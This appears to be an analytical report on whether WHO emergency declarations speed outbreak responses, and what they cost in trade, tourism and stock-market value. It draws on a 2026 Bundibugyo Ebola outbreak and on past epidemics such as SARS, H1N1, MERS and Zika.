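The Mission failed to keep its promise on vaccines and treatments and partly kept it on tests. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026) instead calls the outbreak a stress test. CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations) funds much of the vaccine work, so it has an interest in the kinder description, but there was real progress. The main drug trial, PARTNERS, enrolled its first patient on 2 July, 46 days after the declaration. It randomly assigns patients in equal numbers to receive an antibody called MBP134, the antiviral remdesivir, both, or neither, and compares how many have died after 28 days. IPPS says it started and recruited patients faster than any previous randomised trial of Ebola treatments.

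The vaccine response is harder to judge. By Day 100, doses of Ervebo, the only licensed Ebola vaccine, had reached Kinshasa from a release of 70,000 for health workers and a late-stage trial. But Ervebo protects against the Zaire species, and nobody knew whether it worked against Bundibugyo. WHO's advisers had ranked it low in May but changed their minds at the end of July, after new data suggested it might give some cross-protection. According to CEPI's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, its vaccine programme was $128 million short.

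Progress after Day 100 was slower. Global Health EDCTP3's *Four new projects launched to respond to Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) announced research grants under a "fast-track" emergency scheme on 26 November, 193 days after the declaration. Infokava, a minor outlet, reported in *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) that vaccination of patients' contacts with an experimental vaccine began on 30 November, but this claim needs confirming.

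### Does the declaration set the pace?

Most foreign money and staff for the 2014 Ebola outbreak arrived after WHO declared an emergency, which seems to fit Grépin's claim that the declaration set the international response in motion. But large amounts did not arrive until after August and September, according to *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*. Cases multiplied in those two months and the danger to the rest of the world became clearer, which could have led donors to give even without a declaration. *Understanding Ebola* dates the start of the scale-up to a UN Security Council statement on 9 July, a month before the declaration.

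Comparing the two epidemics helps a little, because WHO declared the emergency so much earlier the second time.

| Interval | West Africa, 2014 | DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From first official report to PHEIC | 138 days | 2 days |
| From PHEIC to about $1 billion paid | 115–145 days | Up to 158 days |
| From first official report to about $1 billion paid | 253–283 days | Up to 160 days |

Money came at least three months sooner in 2026 than in the West African epidemic when counted from the first official report of the outbreak, but no sooner when counted from the declaration. We would expect this pattern if donors start work when WHO declares an emergency, but also if they ignore WHO and respond to case numbers, because the 2026 epidemic grew much faster. By its 23rd week it had 3.2 times as many cases as the West African epidemic had at the same stage, according to Africa CDC data reported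 by Xinhua. Declarations may therefore speed up funding, but this comparison doesn't show that they do.

The evidence on trials is better, and it suggests that preparation makes them faster. Researchers finished the core protocol for the PARTNERS trial at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024. When Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, broke out in Rwanda that September, the trial enrolled patients within three weeks of the outbreak's declaration. WHO never declared that outbreak a PHEIC. In 2026, when there was a PHEIC, the same trial took more than twice as long, partly because it needed new annexes for Bundibugyo virus and for the DRC and Uganda. Similarly, the Serum Institute of India, which manufactures Oxford's vaccine, could make doses within two weeks because it already knew the underlying technology.

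Uganda's outbreak is another reason for doubt. The declaration of 17 May covered both Uganda and the DRC, so it can't explain why their outbreaks went so differently. Uganda reported 20 cases in all and announced on 28 July that it had stopped local transmission, while the DRC had 5,514 cases by Day 100, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). The comparison is uneven, though, because Uganda began with only two confirmed cases.

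There is a strong case that conditions on the ground caused the delays in the DRC. The first delay came before WHO could declare an emergency, because the standard test in Bunia was designed for the Zaire species and came back negative. Violence then kept responders away from patients. The Red Cross counted 11 violent incidents in the first 100 days, with 12 volunteers injured, and in late November fighting in Ituri cut health teams off from some communities. In August, 60% of recent deaths had occurred outside Ebola treatment centres. Donors then paid hundreds of millions of dollars, but by mid-November over 65% of deaths were occurring outside health centres, and more than 80% of new cases were people who had not been listed as contacts. By 1 December the DRC had 12,484 confirmed cases and 6,162 deaths, according to WAM's *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000*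 (2026).

West Africa had the same trouble late in its epidemic. By April 2015 the three countries had more treatment beds than patients, but many beds were in the wrong places, and frightened families still kept the sick at home.

This reply can go too far, because some of the conditions on the ground are money problems. Paying contact tracers and fueling ambulances would be cheap, and a health worker who hasn't been paid since spring may struggle to persuade a suspicious village. A declaration is most likely to shorten the steps that wait on somebody's decision, such as the Pandemic Fund's vote two weeks after this one. It can do much less about a closed road. In August WHO recommended security corridors for responders and faster customs clearance, but it had no means of providing either.

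The prospect of a declaration may even slow the response. According to *Learning from Ebola Virus*, the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone sent the World Health Organization falsely low case numbers for months in 2014 to avoid the travel and trade restrictions they expected an alarm to bring.

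## What do declarations cost in trade and tourism?

The West African governments that under-reported Ebola cases in 2014 were right to expect restrictions. Some 44 states imposed travel or trade barriers over Ebola that year, all but two of them after WHO declared an emergency. The declaration's effect on lost revenue is harder to establish, because outbreaks also drive visitors away when WHO declares nothing. South Korea lost about $2.6 billion in tourism revenue to MERS in 2015 without a PHEIC. Declarations probably do most of their economic damage by prompting governments to close borders, rather than by deterring tourists directly.

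### Three routes to a loss

Other governments can close their borders, refuse entry or quarantine arrivals. Airlines can stop flying, and insurers can refuse to cover trips that a government has advised against. Travellers can also cancel even if borders stay open and flights keep running.

Each of these makes the others more likely, so it's hard to say how much any one of them costs. KLM, a major airline at Uganda's Entebbe airport, suspended its flights in 2026 even though it did not consider Uganda risky, according to The Independent (2026), a Ugandan news outlet. Demand had fallen, and other countries required anyone who had been in Uganda or the DRC, including aircrew, to quarantine for 21 days, which made it hard to keep to a schedule. The suspension left some passengers who would still have flown without a flight. Insurers may cause similar losses, but none of the main estimates counts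 them separately.

### Border closures and cancelled trips in 2026

Uganda faced restrictions in 2026 and also imposed them. On 21 May, four days after the declaration, it announced that it was suspending flights, ferries and buses to the DRC (Zawya, 2026). It had confirmed only two cases by then, both in Congolese nationals. Rwanda partly blocked its own crossing with the DRC. The Congolese health minister, Roger Kamba, objected that the DRC had left its border open when Rwanda had Marburg virus.

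On 28 May Uganda closed its western border, with exceptions for the Ebola response, aid, security and some cargo. But in early June officials tightened the rules at Mpondwe, a busy crossing into North Kivu province, and the queue of lorries on the Ugandan side grew to more than a mile. ABC News' *Traders face big losses after Uganda closes Congo border over Ebola contagion* (2026) describes a trader whose plantains were going bad in the queue, and at least seven lorries of fish bound for the Congolese cities of Beni and Butembo. A local surveillance officer defended the measures, saying that moving cargo also means moving people.

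A week later lorries were crossing again, but slowly, because health workers had to screen drivers and disinfect vehicles. One driver waited four days on the Congolese side and lost his load, according to allAfrica's *Uganda's Movement Restrictions Cripple Cross-Border Trade* (2026). The closure also threatened the treatment of nearly 900 Congolese with HIV who attend a hospital in north-western Uganda.

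Informal exports through Mpondwe, which small traders carry across without full customs paperwork, were worth about $131 million in 2023, or roughly $360,000 a day. A month-long closure that stopped all of this trade would cost about $11 million in exports. The real loss could be smaller because some traders use footpaths, or larger because this figure excludes formal trade. Uganda and the DRC traded more than $1 billion in goods in the 2024/25 financial year.

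The restrictions on Uganda mostly hurt tourism. The United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in Uganda, sent returning Americans through designated airports and monitored them for 21 days. Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Jordan, the Bahamas and Taiwan also imposed bans, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). Hundreds of Ugandan Rotarians had already paid for visas and bookings for a convention in Taiwan. Hotels and tour operators had to refund deposits. Amos Wekesa, a Ugandan tourism entrepreneur, described a nearly empty flight from Entebbe to Kigali in what should have been peak season.

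Uganda's own restrictions also caused some of these losses. The health ministry suspended concerts, marathons and festivals in Kampala and high-risk border districts. The country also suspended the Martyrs' Day celebrations of 3 June, which normally attract tens of thousands of visitors. Organisers moved a regional basketball tournament to Egypt and postponed an African standards conference.

Ugandan officials blamed part of the damage on health agencies, which they said had driven tourists away by reporting Uganda's 19 cases together with the hundreds in the DRC. Tedros said in June that the practice had caused confusion and had since been corrected. An alert could plausibly do harm this way, because someone who reads "Ebola in Congo and Uganda" can't tell that nearly all the cases are in Congo. But the officials had an interest in blaming the agencies, and they gave no figures.

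The World Travel & Tourism Council, an industry body, warned that alarm could also hurt African destinations without Ebola, as TTR Weekly (2026) reported. But Wekesa saw crowded airports that June in Tanzania, which also borders the DRC. Some tourists may have gone there instead of Uganda, in which case Uganda's loss was larger than the region's.

There appears to be no published estimate of the total losses in 2026. The head of Uganda's hotel owners' association saw signs of stability by 10 June but expected a slow return to normal. The restrictions may also have helped contain the disease, as Uganda stopped local transmission within two months of closing its border, although contact tracing may have been the reason. WHO argued that closures push people onto unofficial paths where nobody screens them. Zambia kept its 1,600-kilometre border with the DRC open.

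### What the older estimates measure

The best-known estimate for a declared emergency comes from Mexico, where H1N1 influenza first drew attention in 2009. *The economic impact of H1N1 on Mexico's tourist and pork sectors* (Rassy and Smith, 2013) used tourist arrivals to calculate that the country lost almost a million overseas visitors and about $2.8 billion. The losses lasted five months, mostly because Europeans were slow to return. WHO declared the emergency very soon after the first reports of cases, so there was hardly any time when travellers knew about the virus but not the declaration.

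Mexico also ended the year with a $27 million trade deficit in pork. Pork output fell in most of the country, and somewhat more where there was more influenza, but the correlation was weak (0.37), so influenza rates account for only about a seventh of the variation. *AH1N1 impact on the Mexican pork meat market* (Ayala and Chapa, 2017) estimates that the supposed risk of catching the virus from pork cost $94 million, based on a model of how households choose between meats and then a model of the whole economy.

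The popular name "swine flu" seems to explain those losses better than the PHEIC does. According to *From isolation to revival*, a study of trade after global health emergencies, misleading names contributed to 17 countries' bans on pork from the United States. China kept its ban until mid-December.

The same study reports that exports fell by 55% in Liberia and 19% in Sierra Leone in 2014. Guinea's exports grew by 10% that year, then fell by 14% in 2015. Such year-on-year changes can easily mislead. By the same measure, exports fell by 21% in Mexico and 18% in the United States in 2009, when a global recession was shrinking trade almost everywhere. Liberia and Sierra Leone both export iron ore, and its price fell sharply in 2014, so Ebola can't account for their whole decline. Still, the damage in the three countries was severe enough that the World Bank called it "crippling" in January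 2015, while most other African countries had avoided major losses.

The United Nations Development Programme's *A Socio-economic Impact Assessment of the Zika Virus* (2017) put the loss to Latin America and the Caribbean at $7–18 billion over three years. The range comes from three scenarios with different infection rates, according to Down To Earth's *In some countries, the total cost of Zika*. BusinessDay reports that Brazil bore the largest share in absolute terms, but the Caribbean suffered an impact five times that of South America, particularly through lost tourism. The estimate is weak evidence of the declaration's own effect, because it depends on how many people catch the virus and starts in 2015, before WHO declared the Zika emergency in February 2016.

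### Losses without a declaration

South Korea's MERS outbreak is the best evidence that tourists can stay away without a declaration. Doctors confirmed the first case on 20 May 2015, in a man who had returned from the Middle East, and the outbreak went on to infect 186 people and kill 38. WHO did not declare a PHEIC or issue any travel restrictions, but travellers had cancelled 100,000 visits by 17 June, according to *Exploring the Determinants of Perceived Risk of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome*.

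In *Economic impact of the 2015 MERS outbreak on the Republic of Korea*, Joo, Maskery and colleagues estimated how much spending by foreign visitors the country lost. They first forecast how many foreigners would have come without MERS, using a statistical model that extends past trends and seasonal patterns in monthly arrivals from January 2011 to May 2015. They then subtracted the actual arrivals from the forecast and multiplied the difference by average spending per visitor.

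From June to September, 2.1 million fewer visitors came than the model predicted, a shortfall of 37%. July was the worst month, at 58% below the forecast. Arrivals returned to the predicted level in October but never rose above it, so people seem to have cancelled their trips rather than postponed them. The loss was $2.6 billion (plausible range $1.9–3.2 billion), or about $14 million for each person infected. Treating the patients cost only about $12 million in total.

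The model attributes the whole shortfall to MERS, including any part that had another cause. But a fall of 58% in one month, followed by a full recovery once the outbreak had faded, is hard to explain any other way. Travel advisories issued by Taiwan, Hong Kong and several places in mainland China may have contributed to the fall. Visitor numbers fell most from places near South Korea and from places that had suffered large SARS outbreaks, which suggests that experience of an earlier epidemic mattered.

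During the SARS epidemic of 2003, before the PHEIC existed, tourist arrivals in Hong Kong dropped by 68%, and airlines in Asia and North America lost about $7 billion in revenue, according to *Infectious disease and economics*. Singapore Airlines put 6,600 flight staff on unpaid leave. SARS shows that an outbreak can sharply reduce tourism without a formal emergency declaration. It is a weaker test than MERS, though, because WHO issued a warning about the epidemic two months before the drop in Hong Kong, so it doesn't show that this can happen without an official alarm.

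Food producers can also lose a lot of money even when no PHEIC is declared. When H7N9 bird flu broke out in China in 2013, the poultry industry lost more than 40 billion yuan, according to *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks*.

| Outbreak | PHEIC | Estimated loss | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Did not exist yet | $30–100 billion | Cost to the world economy |
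| H1N1, Mexico, 2009 | Yes | $2.8 billion | Missing tourists |
| H7N9, China, 2013 | No | Over 40 billion yuan | Poultry industry's losses |
| MERS, South Korea, 2015 | No | $2.6 billion | Forecast minus actual foreign visitors |
| Zika, Latin America and Caribbean, 2015–2017 | Yes | $7–18 billion | Scenarios of infection rates |

South Korea lost almost as much tourism revenue without a PHEIC as Mexico lost with one. The two countries differ in many ways, and Mexico's losses came during a recession, but these figures give no evidence that tourists wait for a WHO declaration before cancelling trips.

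### What does the declaration add?

Governments seem to behave differently from tourists. *Provoking Barriers* (2017), by the policy researcher Catherine Worsnop, recorded when, if ever, each of 194 states first imposed travel or trade barriers over Ebola in West Africa. The PHEIC came months after the first official report, which helps separate reactions to the declaration from reactions to the outbreak. Only Gambia and Bahrain imposed barriers before the declaration. The other 42 states did so from 9 August onward, starting the day after the declaration, and almost half of all the states that imposed barriers did so within two weeks of it.

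Worsnop then tested whether the epidemic itself could explain the timing. Using a statistical model that accounted for the number of Ebola cases or deaths, she estimated that 1.29 more states a day imposed new barriers in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, or about 18 more states in total. The increase remained when she accounted for the number of newspaper articles about Ebola. The severity of the outbreak had no clear relation to the number of new barriers.

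Other events in early August might still explain the rush. Two infected American health workers flew home on 2 August, and Spain had a case on 7 August. Worsnop replies that countries imposed almost no barriers in the week after the first flight, and that WHO's committee had begun its meeting before the Spanish case was confirmed. But governments may need a week to draft a travel ban, so her first point isn't conclusive. She also found that rich countries were no more likely than poor ones to impose barriers in those two weeks, which counts against the idea that powerful governments panicked and pushed WHO into declaring an emergency. African states were more likely to impose them, and some may already have been considering a ban.

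A second wave of barriers came in the week of 12 October, just after a nurse in Texas caught Ebola from a patient. WHO made no new declaration that week, so bad news can set off restrictions without one.

The study shows when states acted more reliably than it shows how many would eventually have acted without the declaration. Some of those 18 states might have closed their borders in September or October anyway. The declaration would then have added a few weeks of restrictions from each of them, which is a real loss for West Africa but smaller than the full harm from the barriers. Worsnop did not estimate a cost in dollars, and she studied only one epidemic.

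Domestic politics may explain why governments respond to a declaration that contains little new information. In 2009, 47 states imposed barriers over H1N1 against WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that they wanted protection from political blame. If the disease arrives anyway, a minister who closed the border can say that he tried. Voters may be less willing to forgive inaction once WHO has declared an emergency.

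WHO's advice against barriers may also deter some governments from imposing them. In 2014, 150 states imposed none, and a few of them might have if WHO had said nothing. Nobody can count those cases, but they could make the net effect of a declaration smaller than the surge in August suggests.

The 2026 restrictions fit this pattern but add little evidence for it. The United States and Canada acted within days of both the PHEIC and the first public news of the outbreak. Uganda had a reason to close its border even without a WHO declaration, because there was an Ebola epidemic in a neighboring country.

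### Why a government might report late

Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) call the trade and travel restrictions that follow a report of an outbreak "reporting sanctions". A country that reports an outbreak may receive medical help, but it may also lose exports and tourists. If it doesn't report the outbreak, the disease may die out before anyone notices.

Suppose that prompt reporting would cost a country $200 million in lost trade and bring $50 million in help, a net loss of $150 million. If the government stays silent, there is a 60% chance that the outbreak fades and costs the country nothing, and a 40% chance that it grows and becomes public anyway, costing $400 million in losses and still bringing $50 million in help. The expected loss from silence is 40% of $350 million, or $140 million. Silence therefore saves the country an expected $10 million, but it is much worse for the neighbours,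 whose losses are not in this calculation.

When a government reports an outbreak, WHO may use the information to declare an emergency. If a declaration makes other governments quicker to impose barriers to trade and travel, it raises the expected cost of reporting.

China told WHO about SARS on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on 16 November 2002, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The disease eventually reached 29 countries. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay was concealment and how much was confusion about a new disease. Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease*, examined how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that governments' unwillingness to report caused delays, as well as their inability to detect disease.

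Inability to detect outbreaks is still a major problem, as the DRC's unsuitable Ebola test showed in 2026. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* named shortages of staff, diagnostic tests and funding as major obstacles, alongside political and economic ones. Inability and reluctance to report can overlap, because a government that expects to suffer for finding an outbreak has little reason to pay for laboratories that would find one.

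### Paying states that report

Meningitis in Africa provides the best evidence that incentives can change reporting. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to have a meningitis vaccine, which cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi authorities reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so countries had a reason not to disclose cases. In 1996, after another large outbreak, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccines to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

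*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases before and after each policy change. After the Saudi rule, about 5% more of the countries stopped reporting each year. Once reporting brought vaccines, about 6% more of them reported each year. Neither policy applied to measles, and measles reporting showed no similar changes. The countries that stopped reporting meningitis were mostly those with few past cases, which could credibly claim to have no outbreak.

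The evidence that the vaccine scheme increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule reduced it. With measles as a comparison, the fall in reporting after the Saudi rule was smaller and statistically doubtful, while the later rise remained. WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis at the same time as the vaccine scheme, which may explain part of the rise. But the new method should have increased reporting most in the countries with the most meningitis, and reporting rose more in other countries.

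Compensation for lost trade would be much more expensive than vaccines. South Korea's lost tourism revenue in 2015 was about 43 times the $60 million that the UN's emergency fund released for Ebola in May 2026. A smaller payment might still work, because it only has to make reporting a better choice than silence. In the example above, an extra $20 million for prompt reporting would reduce the government's loss from $150 million to $130 million, which is less than the expected loss from silence.

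The payment would have to be reliable, which is a serious difficulty because donors have been slow to pay their Ebola pledges. A finance minister won't give up tourism revenue for another pledge. It would also be better to reward governments for reporting an outbreak than for the declaration. If only a PHEIC released the money, governments would have a reason to lobby for one, and those that reported early and contained their outbreaks would get nothing. The vaccine scheme avoided this by tying supplies to case counts in the affected districts.

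Worsnop suggests making barriers less attractive to the governments that impose them. WHO could publicly name those governments, but it depends on its members for money and cooperation, and it named none of them over H1N1 or the 2014 Ebola epidemic. She sees more promise in persuading the public that barriers don't stop disease, since a travel ban protects a minister politically only if voters believe it works. She doubts that an alert below the PHEIC would help, because any WHO announcement about a serious outbreak might provoke some states to close their borders.

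Even a well-designed payment to the government might not reach the people who lose most from a border closure. Rassy and Smith argue that better data would let governments direct emergency money to the industries and regions that suffer most. It would be easier to direct money to Mexico's hotels, which appear in official statistics, than to the informal traders at Mpondwe.

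## How do stock markets react to WHO declarations?

Stock markets as a whole have not reacted consistently to WHO's emergency declarations. Of the first six, only the COVID-19 declaration preceded a clear worldwide fall, and most of that fall came about a month later, once the virus was spreading in Europe. Shares in drug and biotechnology companies seem to do well around disease news, though the evidence is weaker than the studies' conclusions suggest.

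Share prices move within minutes of news, while trade and tourism figures come out monthly. If investors learn anything new from a declaration, prices should move when WHO announces it.

### How an event study works

A fall in share prices during an outbreak is weak evidence that the outbreak caused it. *Stock market reaction to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ji, Bu and colleagues, 2022) repeats a report that Zika lowered global share prices by 6% in a month in 2016. But investors that winter were also worried about China's economy and the collapse in oil prices, so shares might have fallen just as far without Zika.

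An event study tries to remove these general movements. Researchers first pick an *estimation window*, often 150 to 250 trading days before the event, and use it to learn how a share normally moves with the wider market. They fit a straight line to the daily returns (percentage changes in price):

R = α + β × Rm + error

R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of a benchmark, usually a broad market index. α is the share's average return on days when the benchmark doesn't move. β measures how strongly the share follows the benchmark, so a share with a β of 1.2 typically falls by 1.2% when the benchmark falls by 1%. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains that the estimation window has to end before the event window begins, because otherwise days affected by the event would be used to estimate normal returns.

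For each day around the event, the line gives an *expected return*. The *abnormal return* is the difference between what happened and what the line predicted:

AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. Finally, they check whether the CAR is larger than the share's ordinary random movement could easily produce.

In this invented example, an airline's share has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2, and WHO declares an emergency on day 0.

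| Day | Benchmark | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.15% | −4.15% | −3.0% |
| 1 | +0.5% | +0.65% | −0.35% | −1.0% |
| 2 | −0.5% | −0.55% | −0.05% | +0.5% |

The CAR over the three days is −3.5%. If the airline's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, the standard deviation over three days is 1.5% times the square root of three, or 2.6%, because random daily movements partly cancel out. Dividing −3.5% by 2.6% gives a t-statistic of −1.35. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2, which chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, so this fall isn't statistically significant.

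Day 0 on its own would just pass the test, because −3.0% divided by 1.5% is −2.0. But over a 31-day window, the airline would have to lose about 16% to pass. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) therefore advises keeping the event window as short as possible. It also says that the event date must be the day the market first learns the news, which is a problem for WHO declarations because investors can often anticipate them.

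Even a significant result only describes how prices moved relative to a benchmark. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that concluding the event caused the movement requires further assumptions. The most important one here is that no other big news arrived in the same days.

### Six declarations, one exception

*This time is indeed different* (Schell, Wang and Huynh, 2020) is the most direct test of how stock markets react to WHO declarations. It covers 26 national stock indices around the first six PHEICs, from H1N1 to COVID-19. For each declaration, it uses a 250-day estimation window and seven event windows, the longest running from the declaration to 30 trading days after it. The benchmark is the MSCI World Index, which tracks large and medium-sized companies in developed countries.

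*This time is indeed different* found no consistent pattern in how stock markets reacted to six WHO announcements, although all six were formally the same kind of event. Over 30 days, only COVID-19 brought a significant fall.

The exception is much less informative than it looks. Its window runs for thirty trading days from 30 January 2020 to 12 March, the last day in the data and one of the worst days for shares in decades. The window therefore includes the Italian lockdown, a crash in the oil price and WHO's use of the word "pandemic", so nobody can attribute a fall over those six weeks to Tedros's announcement at the start.

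The benchmark could also have hidden a fall in the five results that show no significant one. If a declaration took 2% off every share in the world, the MSCI World Index would fall by 2%, the market model would predict a 2% fall for a national index with a β of 1, and the abnormal return would be zero. The study can detect that some countries did worse than their usual relation to the world market would predict, but it can't detect a fall that all of them shared. This matters less for Zika or Ebola, whose damage one would expect to be regional, than for an influenza pandemic.

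The estimation window for H1N1 also covers the worst of the financial crisis. WHO declared the emergency in April 2009, and the preceding 250 trading days include the failure of Lehman Brothers. Price movements in that baseline period were so large that a moderate reaction to influenza would hardly stand out against them.

With 26 indices, six declarations and seven windows, researchers could run 1,092 tests, and about 55 would look significant at the 5% level even if no declaration had ever moved a price. So a significant result for a single country means little, and the lack of a common pattern is the more trustworthy finding.

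Most studies of individual outbreaks find that national markets barely react. *The COVID-19 Outbreak and Affected Countries Stock Markets Response* cites a study of eight Asian and Canadian markets in which SARS hurt only those of China and Vietnam. It also cites a study of Zika in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, where the average return on the days after bad news about the virus was −0.90% and the worst was −4.87%. Only Brazil's index had large losses. The losses were sometimes brief as well. *COVID-19 pandemic and capital markets* describes research in which the prices of shares that the media had linked to Ebola tended to reverse within a day of the headlines.

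Share prices in a single industry can fall much further than a market index. Shares in Taiwan's tourism sector lost almost 29% within a month of the SARS outbreak there in 2003, according to earlier research summarised in *Short-Term Stock Performance of Health Care Companies in Times of Viral Epidemics* (Alberti, Herberger and Ender, 2023). That fall happened even though no PHEIC had been declared.

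SARS also offers a rough comparison for the early weeks of COVID-19. *Covid-19 and SARS*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that American and Japanese shares followed roughly the same path in the first 25 trading days after news of each outbreak. WHO declared a PHEIC during those days in 2020 but could not have done so in 2003. If the declaration had badly frightened investors, the two paths would probably have separated. This evidence is only suggestive, because the world economy was in a different state in 2003 and WHO had issued a global alert over SARS.

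### January and March 2020

Studies of COVID-19 disagree about which announcement moved prices, partly because they choose different event days. Ji and colleagues used 23 January, when the authorities closed off the Chinese city of Wuhan, instead of the date of a WHO announcement. They found that markets reacted quickly and negatively to lockdowns, with larger losses in Asia than elsewhere. They also found a second plunge on 24 February, which followed Italy's quarantine of nearly 50,000 people in eleven towns rather than a WHO announcement.

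Their method has some oddities. The benchmark, the Dow Jones Industrial Average of 30 large American companies, is also one of the 13 indices they tested, so its own abnormal return is always zero. Another of the 13 is the VIX, which measures expected volatility and normally rises when shares fall. But other research supports the finding about Asia. In Economics Observatory's *What do we learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2*, a project led by Hong Ru reports that markets in countries that had suffered from SARS reacted faster and more strongly in late January. Markets without that experience started to tumble only in late February, when severe outbreaks began in South Korea and Italy.

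That pattern suggests that the declaration itself did not have a strong effect. Taiwanese investors' memories of SARS in 2003 apparently influenced them more than WHO's wording did. Investors in New York and Taipei heard the same announcement on 30 January, but those who remembered SARS had already begun to sell.

Mainland China can't provide a clean test of the January declaration either, because its stock exchanges were closed for the Spring Festival from 24 January until 3 February. When they reopened, nearly 3,000 shares fell by the maximum allowed in a day, according to *COVID-19 and financial market response in China*. Investors were reacting to ten days of news at once, and the declaration was only part of it.

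More studies cover Tedros's pandemic statement of 11 March 2020. *World capital markets facing the first wave* (Angosto-Fernández and Ferrández-Serrano) found that losses across 80 markets clustered around the days of that announcement. The countries with the largest losses were not those where cases were growing fastest. *Market reaction to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Harjoto and Rossi, 2021) found that the negative effect was significantly larger in emerging markets than in developed ones, especially for small companies. In both groups, the energy and financial sectors did worst.

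Results from South-East Asia appear to differ. *Stock Market Reaction to WHO's COVID-19 Announcement in ASEAN-5 Region* examined the main indices of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand. It found significant abnormal returns on some days around the announcement, but no difference between the days before and after it. By contrast, *Effect of the Universal Health Coverage Healthcare System on Stock Returns* reports that a study of five larger Asian indices, including Shanghai's and Tokyo's, found significantly negative cumulative returns. *Stock market responses to Covid-19* also found a significant reaction in Indonesia's Islamic share index.

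These results don't really contradict each other, because the researchers asked different questions. If an index has abnormal losses of 1% a day both before and after 11 March, its cumulative loss is large, but a before-and-after comparison shows no change. Prices were already crashing before the declaration, so that comparison was unlikely to find much. The choice of index also matters, since Jakarta's Islamic index excludes conventional banks and the main index includes them.

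The bigger difficulty is everything else that happened that week.

| Date in March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Oil falls by about a quarter after Saudi Arabia and Russia fail to agree on cutting production |
| 10 | Italy's national lockdown begins |
| 11 | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, and that evening the United States announces a ban on most travel from Europe |
| 12 | Britain tells people with symptoms to stay at home |
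| 14–17 | Spain and then France lock down |

Time zones make it even harder to separate the effects of the pandemic statement and the travel ban in South-East Asia. Exchanges there had closed hours before Tedros spoke, and when they opened on 12 March, President Trump was announcing the ban or had just done so. Their first prices after the pandemic statement were therefore also their first after the ban. In New York, one afternoon of trading separated the two announcements, but daily closing prices can't isolate it because the change from one close to the next also includes the morning's trading.

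The oil crash is more likely than the WHO declaration to explain energy companies' losses in Harjoto and Rossi's study. It may also explain some of the gap between emerging and developed markets, since several emerging economies depend on oil exports.

Government restrictions probably explain more of the crash than anything WHO said. *COVID-19 and financial market response in China* cites a study by Baker and colleagues, who looked for the causes of large moves in US share prices since 1900. They found that no earlier epidemic, including the 1918 influenza, had moved the market as much as COVID-19. They attributed the difference to restrictions on business and voluntary distancing in an economy now based mostly on services. A SHINE column from the time, *A financial review of the pandemic control*, similarly described the closure of whole countries as unlike anything in earlier epidemics.

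WHO's statement could still have contributed indirectly by making governments impose those restrictions sooner. This is plausible, because states rushed to impose travel and trade barriers after the 2014 Ebola declaration. But Italy had locked down before 11 March, and an event study of share prices can't show whether the American ban would have come later without the statement.

### Who gains?

Drug companies may sell more vaccines during an outbreak, even as hotels lose guests. In *Dangerous infectious diseases*, Donadelli, Kizys and Riedel compared 146 news items about SARS, H1N1, polio and Ebola from 2003 to 2014 with the share prices of 102 drug companies listed in the United States. About 85% of the items came from WHO. The others included vaccine approvals, government orders and research grants.

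On the day of such news, the portfolios they tested gained between 0.18% and 0.39%. Small drug companies gained more than large ones. Over that day and the next six trading days, the gains totalled about 0.5% for a portfolio weighted by company size and 0.8% for the ten smallest companies. The researchers attribute this to investors' mood rather than sound judgement, since vaccines often fail and some of these diseases never spread in the United States.

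This explanation doesn't easily account for the largest gain, 0.39%, which was in an index of information technology companies included as a check. The paper interprets this gain as a sign that the good mood spreads to other industries. A simpler explanation is that the whole market happened to be rising. Most of the SARS news came in the spring of 2003 and much of the H1N1 news in the spring and summer of 2009, when American shares were recovering from long declines. The regression behind these figures does not subtract the market's return.

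Their separate event study does make that correction, and its results are weaker. It could use only 33 of the 146 items, because the windows would otherwise have overlapped. For the ten smallest companies, about half of the events produced a significant abnormal return at the 10% level, compared with the tenth or so expected by chance. So the events probably did affect the share prices of small drug companies. That needn't be irrational, because one government contract can transform a small company's income but barely change a large one's.

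This evidence is about disease news in general, and the sample contains only three PHEIC declarations. *The press releases of the World Health Organization regarding pandemics* covers 60 drug companies in the S&P 500 from 2003 to 2020. It also reports a measurable effect of WHO's announcements, but it too does not separate declarations from other news.

Alberti and colleagues covered a larger sample of 2,136 health care companies across North America, Europe and Asia. Their event day is the first notice from ProMED, an email service that reports new outbreaks, rather than WHO's dates, because an efficient market should react when the news first becomes public. They conclude that health care shares beat the market in pandemics but not reliably in smaller epidemics.

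| Outbreak | Event day | Abnormal return over the next 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 | 26 November 2008 | +16.4% |
| MERS | 20 September 2012 | −2.2% (not significant) |
| Ebola, DRC | 9 May 2018 | +2.5% |
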